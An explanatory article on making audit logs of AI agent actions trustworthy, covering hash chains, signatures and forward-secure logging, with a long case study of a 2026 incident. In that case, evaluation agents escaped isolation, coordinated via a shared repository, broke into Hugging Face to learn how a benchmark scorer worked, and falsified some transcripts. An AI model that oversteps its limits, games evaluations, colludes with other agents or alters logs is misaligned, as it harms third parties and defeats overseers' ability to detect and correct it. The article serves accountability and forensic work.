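# Audit logs of AI agent actions when the agent or its operator cannot be trusted

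## What an audit log of agent actions has to prove, and against whom

An audit log is a running record of what a system did, which someone who wasn't present can use later to check it. Accountants and network administrators have long used such records, and auditors also need them for AI agents, which are AI models that use tools to run code, query databases, send messages and make payments, often with nobody watching each step. When a payment is wrong, or two companies disagree about whether an email was sent, an auditor has to reconstruct what happened from whatever the system left behind.

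The party whose conduct is in question has usually produced the log and stores it on its own machines. Cryptography only partly solves this problem, and how much it helps depends on what the log has to prove and who might be lying.

### Who writes the record

A language model by itself only turns text into more text. A program around it, the *harness*, gives the model its instructions, carries out the tool calls in the model's output and returns the results. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, defines an agent as a model plus a harness. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists logging every step among the harness's functions. The harness, rather than the model, therefore writes the record of a run that people loosely call "the agent's log", though that record includes the model's output.

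A refund case illustrates the other roles. A shop uses an agent to handle refund requests. The shop is the *owner*, the party on whose behalf the agent acts. It pays a support firm, the *operator*, to run the agent on a server, the *host*. The agent calls two outside *services*, a payment company and a mail provider. The *auditor* is whoever later checks what happened, perhaps the shop's accountant or a court-appointed expert. One party can fill several roles. For example, a programmer who runs a coding agent on a laptop for a private project is both owner and operator.

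Harnesses can record a run in great detail. *Agentic process evidence* (Kainan and Hershman, 2026) lists the prompts, the model's chain of thought, its replies, and the tool calls with their arguments and results. Kainan and Hershman work for the software company JFrog and propose their own log format.

Session records that coding agents keep on the user's machine make poor evidence in a dispute, because the user can erase them. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, writes its transcripts as plain text in the user's home directory, where, according to Anthropic's documentation, only the operating system's file permissions protect them. By default the program deletes them after 30 days, and the user can turn off transcript writing altogether. GitHub's Copilot CLI stores a complete record of each session on the user's machine, and GitHub notes that the user can delete it at any time. Anthropic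 keeps the files so that users can resume a session, and local, short-lived, erasable files suit that purpose and help protect privacy.

According to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026), the usual log is a simple file with weaker protection than an operating system gives its own logs, so a malicious tool can overwrite it. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that none of sixteen frameworks keeps a record an outsider can check without trusting the software that wrote it.

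### Accountability, auditability and auditing

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) starts with an example in which a company's agent reads customer records, queries an outside service and sends an email on an employee's behalf. The next day, the recipient reports that the email disclosed something it should not have. This raises the questions of what happened, whether the system complied with policy, and who or what was responsible.

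People tend to confuse accountability, auditability and auditing. *Accountability* is the goal, which is met when an auditor can determine whether the system complied and assign responsibility if it did not. A system has *auditability* if it produces, preserves and exposes enough trustworthy evidence for an auditor to do this. *Auditing* is the work of reconstructing the system's behaviour, checking it against policy and assigning responsibility. Nian and colleagues argue that no agent system can be accountable without auditability. A company cannot make up for missing records by assigning more auditors.

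Nian and colleagues illustrate this with an email case. Suppose a policy check blocked the agent's first email, the agent tried again with different wording, and a person approved the second attempt. If the log holds only the database query and the final email, every line is accurate, but an auditor cannot tell whether this was an ordinary run or a retry that got around the policy. They state the general point as a proposition that if a rule depends on some field, such as who gave approval, and no relevant entry contains that field, then compliance is undecidable, however many other events the log holds.

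They treat the integrity of the evidence as the foundation for everything else, and grade it on four levels: no protection, append-only, hash-chained, and signed. These levels rank techniques but don't specify who operates them, so even a signed log may be weak evidence if the firm under investigation holds the signing key. Official guidance can have the same problem. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes auditability a principle for agents, but makes the deployer, that is, the operator, responsible for configuring tamper-evidence and log protection.

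### Who might be dishonest

"Dishonest" here is shorthand that also covers an agent hijacked by a malicious web page and a harness with a bug in its logging code. Either can leave the same false trail as a party that sets out to deceive, so the auditor has to allow for all of them.

An agent may describe work it never did, and that description is recorded as part of its reply. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* separates the transcript of a run from its outcome for this reason. A flight-booking agent can end by saying it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the airline's database.

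An intruder may take over the server even if the operator is honest. The intruder can then do whatever the harness could do there, including writing to the log and using any key on the machine. At best, the log can still guarantee that an auditor will be able to detect changes to entries written before the break-in, a property that cryptographers call *forward integrity*.

A dishonest operator is worse because it controls the host and the harness from the start, and usually the keys. It also has a motive to alter the log, as when a support firm wants to hide that it refunded the wrong customer. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026), which proposes having services sign receipts, assumes an adversary this strong, who can edit the agent's local logs and controls the operator's runtime, network path and monitoring systems.

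The keeper of the log, which may be a separate company, is another party to guard against. Commercial products such as Langfuse and LangSmith collect an agent's traces and store them for later inspection. A keeper can mislead people without forging anything, by holding entries back or giving different readers different versions.

The last parties to consider are the services that the agent calls. The payment company knows whether a refund request arrived, so its records are useful evidence against the operator. But it has its own interests, and may deny a call or support the operator's story. Figuera assumes that at least one service is honest, and concedes that if every service colludes with the operator, the scheme cannot detect what they fabricate together.

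In practice, these five are often not separate parties. The support firm in the refund case runs the agent, controls the host and keeps the log. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) treats the agent and the team that runs it as one "audited party", and assumes that this party may omit an action but never records one it did not take. The assumption is convenient because an entry in the agent's own log then proves that the action occurred. It is also generous, because a firm that would drop an awkward entry might also add a reassuring one, such as a record of a fraud check that nobody ran.

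### Hashes, keys and a chain of five calls

A *hash function* turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length, called the hash or digest. *Secure Hash Standard (SHS)* (Dang, 2012), the US federal standard from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes digests as a way to detect whether a message has changed since its digest was generated. The standard requires that nobody can feasibly find a message that matches a given digest, or two different messages with the same digest. Hashing involves no secret, so anyone who alters a file can also compute a new digest and replace the one stored next to it.

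A *message authentication code* uses a secret key, so only someone with the key can produce a valid code for a message. The reader needs the same key to check the code. This works for two parties who trust each other, but the code can't prove to a third party who wrote the message, because the reader could have produced it too. NIST notes that such codes protect authenticity and integrity but do not provide non-repudiation.

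With a *digital signature*, the signer keeps a private key, and everyone else can check signatures with the matching public key. The recipient can therefore show a signature to a third party as evidence that the claimed signatory generated it. NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* calls this non-repudiation.

A *hash chain* applies hashing to a whole list. Each entry comes with a hash that covers both the entry and the hash before it. In the notation of Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, slightly simplified:

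hᵢ = SHA-256(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the i-th entry, ‖ joins two strings, SHA-256 is a common hash function, and h₀ is a fixed starting value. Suppose the shop's agent makes five tool calls to settle one request, and the harness logs each one.

| Entry | Tool call | Hash in the log |
|---|---|---|
| e₁ | Read order 1182 | h₁, from h₀ and e₁ |
| e₂ | Read the shop's refund policy | h₂, from h₁ and e₂ |
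| e₃ | Ask the manager to approve a refund of $450; answer: yes | h₃, from h₂ and e₃ |
| e₄ | Refund $450 through the payment company | h₄, from h₃ and e₄ |
| e₅ | Email a confirmation to the customer | h₅, from h₄ and e₅ |

To verify the log, the auditor starts from h₀, recomputes the five hashes and compares them with those in the log.

If someone changes $450 to $45 in entry 4 and nothing else, the recomputed hash does not match h₄. If they also replace h₄ with the recomputed hash, the check fails at entry 5 instead, because the harness computed h₅ from the old h₄. If they delete entry 3, the check fails at entry 4, because the harness computed h₄ from h₃ and the preceding hash is now h₂. Inserting a false entry between 2 and 3 makes the check fail at entry 3 for the same reason.

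The chain gives less protection to its most recent entries. If entry 5 is removed, the first four still form a valid chain. This is called *truncation*, and it can happen without an attacker. In Shaw's refund example, a database crashes just after the agent has paid out $450 and loses its last few seconds of writes. On restart, the shorter chain still verifies. Shaw also caused truncation deliberately in a system that allows or refuses an agent's tool calls and logs each decision. With the database set to confirm writes before they were safely on disk, crashes in five runs destroyed the records of seven decisions that clients had already received. Every chain still verified. An invented sixth entry would also pass, because the harness routinely adds entries to the end of the chain.

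The chain also fails against someone who can replace all of it. The support firm could write a $45 refund into entry 4 and recompute h₄ and h₅, and every link would fit. But the firm cannot reproduce the old h₅, because two different histories would need to have the same digest. So if the shop received h₅ on the evening of the run and kept it, the new final hash will not match the shop's copy. NIST's *Hash chain* definition says that the structure provides evidence of tampering, which is true as long as the auditor has at least one hash that the tamperer could not replace.

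The shop's copy has three limits. It reveals that the log has changed but not what the original entries were. It covers only the entries that came before it, so if the shop had received h₃ and nothing later, the firm could still revise entries 4 and 5. And if the hash is unsigned, the firm can claim that the shop made it up. A signature solves this last problem. If the firm signed h₅ when it handed it over, the shop holds something it could not have produced itself, and the firm has to explain why it signed one history in March and presents another in June. A signature on a log that never left the firm offers much less protection, because the firm can sign a rewritten version just as validly.

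### Five things a log may prove

People want a log to prove at least five things, and proving one does not prove the others: that its entries are unchanged, that none are missing, that all readers see the same log, that the entries were true when written, and who acted.

Hash chains are used to show that the *entries are unchanged*, and they do this well when an outside party holds a hash. The guarantee starts when that party receives the hash, so it does not cover anything that happened to an entry between the event and then.

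It is harder to prove *completeness*, meaning that no action is missing from the log. Zhao gives an invented example in which a firm's signed, hash-chained log passes verification. The log lists three emails with attachments to outside addresses, but the firm's mail gateway, which keeps its own record, lists four from the same account. Either someone removed an entry and rebuilt the chain, or the fourth email was never logged. In the second case, a hash would not have helped, no matter who held it.

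Zhao gives a short proof that a log alone cannot settle whether an agent left an action out. Two possible histories can leave exactly the same log, one with an unapproved email that the agent never logged and one without it. A rule based only on the log has to give the same verdict for both, and if the rule is never to be wrong, that verdict can only be "undecidable". One authenticated email is enough to refute the claim that a person approves every such email, provided that the list of approvals is complete and does not cover it. But to support the claim, an auditor needs evidence that no other email exists, for example from a gateway that every email must pass through.

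A log's completeness can also be judged only against rules that say which entries it must contain. *Evidence Coverage for Intent-Bound Execution* (2026) examines three established designs for protected logs and finds that each protects or orders the messages it receives, but the rules about which steps of a run must produce a message have to come from elsewhere. Suppose the shop requires a fraud check before any refund above $400. The absence of a fraud check from the five entries is evidence that the check was skipped only if the harness also had to log every fraud check.

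The requirement that *all readers see the same log* needs its own check, because the support firm could keep two chains, one with a refund of $450 for the payment company and one with a refund of $45 for the shop. Each chain would verify, and each reader may even hold the latest hash of the version they received. Neither reader can discover this *split view* alone. They have to compare hashes with each other, or with somebody who has seen both versions.

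No computation over a log can establish whether its entries were true when written, because that depends on facts outside the log. Kainan and Hershman write that a valid signature establishes neither that a statement includes every relevant fact nor that its claims are true. Dai and colleagues made a harness write false entries in 28 runs, and the harness's own hash chain passed verification in all 28.

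Honest entries can also mislead a reader who thinks they prove more than they do. In the main part of Shaw's experiment, which put 155,946 requests through a system under deliberately induced failures, every decision that reached a client had an entry. But 287 requests had an entry even though the client never got an answer, and 4,548 decisions arrived after the client had stopped waiting. In these cases an entry reading "allowed" was correct, but an auditor who took it to mean that the action went ahead could have been wrong.

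Even a log that is intact, complete, the same for everyone and true may not show who acted. A signature identifies a key, which several people and programs may be able to use. In Zhao's case, a person could have sent the fourth email from the account that the agent used, and the gateway's record does not show whether one did. Nian and colleagues describe the chain that an auditor would have to recover, which runs from the user to the agent, then to an add-on skill, the tool and the service, and may include a human approval. Logs tend to record only the last actor. For instance, when one agent delegates a task to another, the entry may name only the second.

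Approvals are especially hard to prove. Entry 3 of the refund log records the manager's approval. If the harness itself displayed the question and recorded the click, the entry establishes only that someone confirmed something under the manager's account. Zhao would look instead for a grant from a separate authorisation server, approved beforehand by a signed-in person and specific to the action, here naming the customer and the $450. Even that would not show whether the manager understood what the agent was about to do.

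## The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face: investigating agents from their records

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark in which a model has to exploit a weakness in software and retrieve a secret string, the flag, as proof. Each agent was supposed to work alone, without open internet access. But some of the tasks were impossible, and agents that were stuck on them looked for ways to cheat. They found one another through a shared software repository, which they used as a message board and as a route to the internet. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted roughly 1,200 agents on the board, about 700 of which joined the attack. Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran code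 on Hugging Face's production servers and took credentials, private code and some private data. OpenAI acknowledged its involvement on 21 July and calls the incident a "warning shot" in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

In the refund case's terms, OpenAI was the owner, the operator and the keeper of the log, and Hugging Face was a service that the agents called without its consent. OpenAI's machines held transcripts of what the agents did and how they reasoned. Hugging Face could see what reached its own servers. For a week after the attack, OpenAI did not know that its agents had carried it out, and Hugging Face did not know whose agents they were.

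### What Hugging Face could recover

Hugging Face published the first public account, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), on 16 July and a detailed timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) reprints the timeline's summary. Hugging Face recovered 17,613 actions by the agents, according to its animated replay of the attack, *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion*, and grouped them into about 6,280 clusters. The first action dates from 02:28 UTC on 9 July and the last from 14:14 UTC on 13 July.

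The record of these actions comes from the agents' logs, some of which Hugging Face's staff retrieved while stopping the intrusion. The logs were in a sandbox, an isolated environment for running code, which the agents had taken over from a customer of another cloud company and used as their base. The staff then matched the commands in those logs with Hugging Face's own records from its programming interface and from the machines that process datasets. A match can confirm that a command reached Hugging Face's systems, whereas the agents' logs alone show only that an agent issued it.

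Hugging Face retrieved only some of the logs, so the figure of 17,613 is incomplete, and the company's summary does not estimate how many actions are missing. The agents had also encrypted many of their payloads, and Hugging Face deciphered most of them but not all. *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary by the IT firm noze, reports that a plain search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets that turned up after decoding. The rest were also in the logs, but an auditor would have had to decode the entries to find them.

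The logs also did not show who was behind the attack. On 16 July, Hugging Face could tell that an autonomous agent system was at work, but not which model powered it. It thought the model might be a commercial one with its safeguards broken, or an *open-weight* one, which anyone can download and run.

Hugging Face used AI agents to analyze the logs because they contained more than 17,000 events, too many to review by hand in reasonable time. The agents did in hours what the company says would usually take days. It first tried leading models through commercial services, but the analysis required submitting large numbers of real attack commands and pieces of malicious code. The providers' safeguards blocked these requests because, in Hugging Face's words, they "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". noze names the models as Claude Opus and Fable, both from Anthropic. Hugging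 Face then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, and ran it on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company. It did not argue against safeguards on commercial models, but it advised others to choose and vet a model they can run themselves before an incident happens. Otherwise, an auditor's ability to analyze a log may depend on another company's usage policy.

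### How the two companies matched their records

On 17 July, the day after the first disclosure, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August, describes how the company learned that the intruder was its own. On 19 July, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity in OpenAI's research systems, where agents were by then attacking OpenAI itself. Nothing yet linked this activity to Hugging Face. The next day, OpenAI's staff reviewed files from an account at an outside storage service, which the agents had been using as a staging area, and found Hugging Face credentials.

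OpenAI told Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials in its response to the break-in. Hugging Face said its investigation had also turned up the name of an OpenAI server and the same storage account. These matches are good evidence that both companies were looking at the same incident, because each had collected its details before it knew what the other had. An error in one company's logs is unlikely to have produced matching details in the other's. The matches do not show how much the agents did.

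OpenAI had the transcripts, so it could have known earlier. It uses automated monitors that read agents' chains of thought, but it did not run them on these evaluations. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be slightly optimistic, because OpenAI also says it used hindsight from its investigation to improve its monitoring for this kind of behaviour.

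OpenAI staff had also seen parts of the problem. In late May an internal team noticed an agent using a message board and some forbidden internet access. On 27 June, according to OpenAI's technical report, staff traced a security alert to an ExploitGym evaluation and advised that the run could continue. When the agents' traffic brought down the repository on 4 July, OpenAI rebuilt it, which cleared the message board then in use. OpenAI preserved the old system's storage, but the outside investigators, who arrived at the end of July, saw only one transcript from before the rebuild. OpenAI assured them that they were missing no critical step from the ten days leading up to it.

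### Six days on OpenAI's premises

The outside investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, who joined them as a contractor. They reached an agreement with OpenAI on 29 July and started that evening. OpenAI had planned on two days, but invited them back on 5 and 6 August and again on 15 and 16 August. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which they estimated was worth about $400,000.

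The agreement listed seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what the agents did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, how they collaborated, and whether the benchmark itself had contributed to their behaviour. The scope ran from 26 June to 13 July, but almost all the transcripts the investigators read were from 7 July or later.

The investigators worked from two records. One was a copy that OpenAI had made of the message board on 20 July. The relevant part of the repository held some 20 million files and directories, of which about 1.2 million were pieces of messages or files that agents had sent each other. The investigators reassembled these into about 63,000 messages and 6,000 files, plus a few thousand items they could not classify. They worked with an OpenAI researcher to check that the remaining 18.8 million entries did not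 look like deliberate communication.

The other record was a set of about 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's actions and raw chain of thought. At first the investigators had only about 285, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. Such a search can miss an agent that helped to organise the attack but carried out none of its steps. After the investigators objected that the data was incomplete, OpenAI gave them 1,196 transcripts, some of which they already had, from a simpler search for any agent that had used the main board that week.

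Wijk and colleagues had two records of the same events, so they could estimate how much was missing. They drew 100 messages at random from the board and looked in the transcripts for the action that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their set accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. However, most transcripts lacked some of their agent's activity, in part because the agents' containers had been resetting, so the share of board activity that the researchers could read was a bit over 90%. Hugging Face's summary has no comparable figure. The test can reveal a message without a transcript but not a message that is missing from the board. Dai and colleagues measured how much a second record adds in general in *Hearsay*.

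The transcripts were far too long for three people to read. Many ran to millions of tokens (the word fragments in which models process text). The investigators therefore had agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, do most of the reading. As at Hugging Face, safeguards blocked their work. In their case the provider, OpenAI, was also the company under investigation, and it switched the safeguards off for them.

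### What the investigators could not establish

The investigators could not determine exactly when most actions happened. The transcripts gave approximate start and end times for each agent but no times for individual actions, and OpenAI said it could not reconstruct these within the limits of time and computing power. The investigators estimated the times themselves and checked their method against 20 actions for which OpenAI had retrieved the exact time.

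They also don't know why a large share of the agents stopped at about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, including all eleven that their analysis had picked out as the main coordinators of the attack. They suspect that an outside process killed the runs. The transcripts break off without an explanation, but somebody at OpenAI might be able to find out.

Some communication went through channels that neither record covered, such as files on outside services, but scans of the transcripts suggested that this was a small minority. OpenAI estimated that the copy contained at least 95% of the messages sent through the repository. The investigators found this figure plausible but did not check it carefully.

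Agents had also tampered with some of the records, and over 7% of the transcripts contained false entries. The investigators found only small, obvious changes but could not rule out others that left no trace.

The investigators could not rule out that agents had altered the message board before OpenAI copied it on 20 July. By 19 July, agents had gained administrator rights on the cluster that ran the repository. The investigators think tampering is unlikely, because agents had little reason to do it and the investigators saw some try to edit or delete messages but none succeed. However, the investigators had no transcripts from 14 to 19 July, so they could not check. Cryptographers devised forward integrity for this situation. If an outsider had held a hash of the board from 13 July, the investigators could have compared it with the copy.

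The AI analysis added uncertainty. The analysis agents produced well over a thousand pages, and the investigators admit that they had to take much of it on trust. One agent overlooked a large amount of data while drafting a chart, and nobody noticed for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysis agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an attacking agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to private Hugging Face code and had given the change an innocuous description. The analysis agent's account did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second analysis agent, asked to review the case, suggested that the first might have overstated the concern, because other agents on the board had approved the step.

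GPT-5.6 Sol had itself powered about 5% of the agents in the attack, and an internal research model had powered nearly all the others. The investigators noticed no lies in GPT-5.6 Sol's analysis, but they write that they might not have detected any, and that reading these transcripts could have made the model more inclined to side with other agents. Hugging Face avoided this problem by accident, when it had to turn to a model from a different company. The investigators say they could not have completed an investigation of this size in the time they had without AI help.

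### OpenAI's control over the terms

Ideally, an auditor chooses what to examine, but here OpenAI, the company under investigation, defined the dates, supplied the data and could edit the result. The investigators had no direct access to OpenAI's systems. They could request datasets, but OpenAI decided what to hand over. They also could not question the main model, which OpenAI had shut down and encrypted after the incident. OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted, and the investigators noticed nothing to suggest otherwise, but they could not compare the transcripts with the originals.

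OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report, though the two sides had agreed from the start that the report could describe the scope and terms of the work in general. Where OpenAI removed something, they looked for a description of the gap that both could accept. The report opens by stating that, except where noted, OpenAI redacted nothing that mattered to the report's conclusions. This statement is useful because readers who cannot see the removed text at least learn whether the people who saw it think it important. The redactions were still considerable. A private version for OpenAI quoted over 100 passages of agents' reasoning verbatim, but OpenAI limited the public version to thirty, so the investigators paraphrased others. OpenAI also withheld some figures and part of the background on how it had trained and used the main model.

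On the day the reports came out, Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, pointed out in Fortune what OpenAI had still not disclosed. The investigators acknowledge that METR depends on good working relationships with AI companies and that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in. They say these considerations influenced their judgement calls in drafting and in negotiating redactions, but they stand by their claims and conclusions. They also praise OpenAI for sharing more than a thousand transcripts and answering questions while its own investigation was still going on, and call the exercise an excellent precedent.

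Their own account supports both views. OpenAI twice responded to criticism of its data, and the report changed a good deal as a result. For example, until the third visit the investigators thought "PHASEONE" was a stage in one of the agents' projects, when it was the name of an agent that had organised much of the work. But a report based on the two days originally planned would have been worse, and the decision to extend the visit was OpenAI's. The scope also limited the investigation, because it excluded the attack on OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. The investigators would have needed the transcripts from that attack to find out whether anybody had altered the message board.

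OpenAI describes the investigation as independent and says that the investigation informed OpenAI's own analysis. It also cites the security company CrowdStrike, which it hired to validate key findings. CrowdStrike was one of the experts assisting OpenAI's outside lawyers.

METR had published a proposal for such investigations on 28 July, the day before the agreement. It described how, after an AI system had acted against its developer's intentions, independent researchers could examine what the system was inclined to do. Six of the seven questions for the OpenAI investigation correspond closely to questions in that proposal, and OpenAI asked for the seventh, on the role of the benchmark. The agreement left out three topics from the proposal: whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, and how the behaviour had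 arisen in training. It also excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and OpenAI's own investigation and planned remedies.

All this depended on OpenAI's consent, because METR and Redwood had to request records from it. The security expert Bruce Schneier asked on his blog why nobody was charging OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement before it knew who was responsible. Whatever the merits of a prosecution, prosecutors can demand those records.

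### Where the accounts agree and differ

Hugging Face's daily counts, as noze gives them, fit the course of events that the investigators reconstructed from OpenAI's data.

| Day | Actions that Hugging Face recovered | Events according to Wijk and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 9 July | 3,779 | Agents take over the outside sandbox that becomes their base |
| 10 July | 1,135 | An agent finds working Hugging Face credentials and posts them on the board |
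| 11 July | 7,677 | Hundreds of agents join the attack, and traffic on the board peaks |
| 12 July | 3,892 | Many agents stop at about 01:30 UTC |
| 13 July | 1,130 | The attack winds down |

Activity in both records peaks on 11 July. One record came from an outside sandbox and the other from a repository inside OpenAI, and the companies that collected them had different interests. The agreement between the records is better evidence for the general course of the attack than either record alone.

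The accounts differ on the agents' motive. Hugging Face's summary describes the whole intrusion as an attempt to steal the solutions to the benchmark. That was a reasonable inference, since the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that seemed to be connected with ExploitGym and a related benchmark. Wijk and colleagues, who had the agents' reasoning, concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. Agents on the board had already worked out how to produce the flags, but they believed the scorer would also check whether they had obtained the flags in the intended way. OpenAI confirms that its version of the scorer made no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores. A record of actions alone would have left the wrong impression of the motive. The agents' reasoning in OpenAI's data corrects that impression, but only to the extent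 that the chains of thought reflect what drove the agents.

Even accounts that draw on the same data disagree on some details. The investigators and OpenAI both quote the same excited line of reasoning from the agent that found the Hugging Face credentials, but the investigators write that it found two working credentials, while OpenAI says 14. They may be counting different things, but the quotation is not enough to tell. The investigators also date the first execution of code on a Hugging Face server to around 16:00 UTC on 11 July, while OpenAI quotes an agent's chain of thought for this step that gives the time as 17:24:54. The investigators had reconstructed their times, and Hugging Face's server logs would be the natural place to check which is right.

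Each company also made statements that only the other could check. OpenAI reports that its agents ran code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories, which Hugging Face can compare with its own logs. Hugging Face says that the agents touched no customer content beyond the five datasets, and OpenAI's transcripts should show any agent that read more. Wording can matter in such comparisons. According to noze, Hugging Face's review of its source code found no unauthorised changes or branches, but OpenAI describes an agent that modified a private repository and proposed a change, after which the branch with the change was deleted. Both can be true if the review concerned only what was left in the code afterwards.

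noze points out that Hugging Face's timeline is one party's account and that no independent forensic examination has confirmed it. A partial check came in September from people who had needed neither company's permission. The agents had left traces on public websites, and a group that included Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, collected them in Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*. They report many behaviours that were not known before, among them that the agents ignored a warning from Hugging Face and searched the company's Slack, its internal messaging system, for information about their evaluation. OpenAI's technical report had already said that agents accessed the messaging platform. The group published its data in redacted form, so anyone can examine the evidence without first agreeing terms with OpenAI. It covers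 only what the agents did in public view, which leaves out most of what happened inside either company's network.

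## Schneier and Kelsey's forward-secure log and its use in Linux

A plain hash chain could not have ruled out tampering with the message board at OpenAI, because the agents that had become administrators of its cluster could have rebuilt the chain. Cryptographers worked on this problem in the 1990s for network servers and smart cards. Almost every Linux system now includes a version of their solution, so many agent operators already have it on their hosts.

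Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee defined the goal, *forward integrity*, in a 1997 technical report. Suppose an intruder takes over a logging machine at time t and learns every secret on it. The log has forward integrity if an auditor can still detect any change the intruder makes to entries recorded before t. In *A New Approach to Secure Logging* (2008), Ma and Tsudik credit Bellare and Yee with the first such definition for audit logs. They stress that it must cover the log as a stream, so that an auditor can also detect whether someone has inserted, deleted or reordered earlier entries. Forward integrity does not stop an intruder from destroying the log, and it does not protect entries written after t.

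An authentication code under one fixed key cannot protect entries written before an intrusion. The host needs the key to write entries, so an intruder who takes over the host gets the key and can compute valid codes for altered old entries. The host therefore has to keep changing its key and destroying the old one. In Bellare and Yee's scheme, each time period has its own key. The host numbers the entries within a period and, at the end, adds a special entry stating how many there were.

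### A key that changes after every entry

Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* (1998), change the key after every entry instead. In their scheme, an untrusted machine writes and stores the log, and a trusted machine is kept in a safe place. The word "untrusted" is a little misleading, because they do not expect that machine to be compromised and only want the log to survive if it is. The two machines communicate occasionally. If they always had a fast and reliable connection, the scheme would be unnecessary, because the untrusted machine could send each entry to the trusted one as it wrote it.

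Their main example is an electronic wallet, such as a smart card, that occasionally connects to a bank's computer. They also list mobile computing agents, which in 1998 meant programs that moved between computers and might run on a hostile one. In the refund case, the untrusted machine would be the support firm's host, and the trusted machine could be a server owned by the shop.

The host chooses a random starting secret, A₁, and sends it, encrypted and signed, to the shop's server. The server checks the message and returns a signed confirmation, which the host writes into the log. If no valid confirmation arrives before a deadline, the host records that and closes the log. After this exchange the server has a record that the log exists, so an intruder who deletes the whole file cannot pretend that there never was one.

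For each entry eᵢ, the host then does three calculations. Without the encryption, and with the entries numbered from 1, they are:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ)

zᵢ = MAC(Aᵢ, hᵢ)

Aᵢ₊₁ = H(Aᵢ)

The first line is the hash chain, with H as the hash function. The second uses the current key, Aᵢ, to compute an authentication code over the latest hash. The third hashes Aᵢ to produce the next key, Aᵢ₊₁, and the host immediately overwrites Aᵢ with it. The host stores eᵢ, hᵢ and zᵢ in the log and keeps only Aᵢ₊₁ in memory.

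To close the log, the host writes a final entry and erases the last key, so someone who breaks in later finds no key. The shop's server can verify the log at any time after receiving it, because it kept A₁. It hashes A₁ to get A₂, hashes A₂ to get A₃, and so on, and recomputes every code.

The full scheme also encrypts each entry under a key derived from Aᵢ and from the entry's type. An intruder therefore cannot read the old entries either, and the server can give a reader the keys to some types of entry but not others. For example, an accountant could read the refunds but not the customers' emails. If a reader misstates an entry's type to get around the restriction, the key they receive will not decrypt the entry.

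### Three entries and a break-in

Suppose the support firm's host logs two tool calls, and then an intruder takes it over.

| Event | Added to the log | Key on the host afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The log starts | Confirmation from the shop's server | A₁ |
| Entry 1: read order 1182 | e₁, h₁, z₁ = MAC(A₁, h₁) | A₂ |
| Entry 2: refund $450 | e₂, h₂, z₂ = MAC(A₂, h₂) | A₃ |
| The intruder breaks in | Nothing | A₃, which the intruder now has too |
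| Entry 3: whatever the intruder likes | e₃, h₃, z₃ = MAC(A₃, h₃) | A₄ |

(The confirmation would be an entry of its own in the real scheme. The table leaves it unnumbered to keep the sums short.)

The intruder wants the log to show a refund of $45. They can edit entry 2 and compute a new h₂, since hashing needs no secret, but computing a matching z₂ requires A₂, which the host erased before the break-in. The intruder has A₃, the hash of A₂, but can't feasibly recover A₂ from it. When the shop's server gets the log, it derives A₂ from its own copy of A₁, recomputes the code for entry 2 and finds a mismatch.

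Entry 3 has no such protection, because the intruder holds A₃ and can compute a code that the server will accept for any text. Entry 2 became safe only when the host replaced A₂. An intruder who arrived after the host wrote the entry but before it changed the key could have altered it. The protection also depends on the host destroying its old keys, which is hard because storage devices and backups can retain data that a program has deleted.

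### Truncation and delayed detection

The authentication codes alone do not reveal truncation. If the intruder removes entry 2 and leaves entry 1, the remaining entry still has a valid code. Without the expected number of entries, the shop's server cannot distinguish this log from the log of an agent that read the order and then did nothing.

Schneier and Kelsey argue that the trusted machine would notice that the log had been shortened, because without A₂ the intruder cannot write a different second entry to continue the log or a valid closing entry to end it. Ma and Tsudik object that a log can stay open for a long time, and that a long gap between entries may be innocent because most systems record events as they happen, at irregular intervals. The host could write entries at a fixed rate to make gaps suspicious, but Ma and Tsudik think this would waste its capacity.

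The objection is weaker for agents whose runs last only minutes, because the harness could open and close a log for each run. An auditor could then treat every unclosed log as suspect, though some would be unclosed only because of an ordinary crash.

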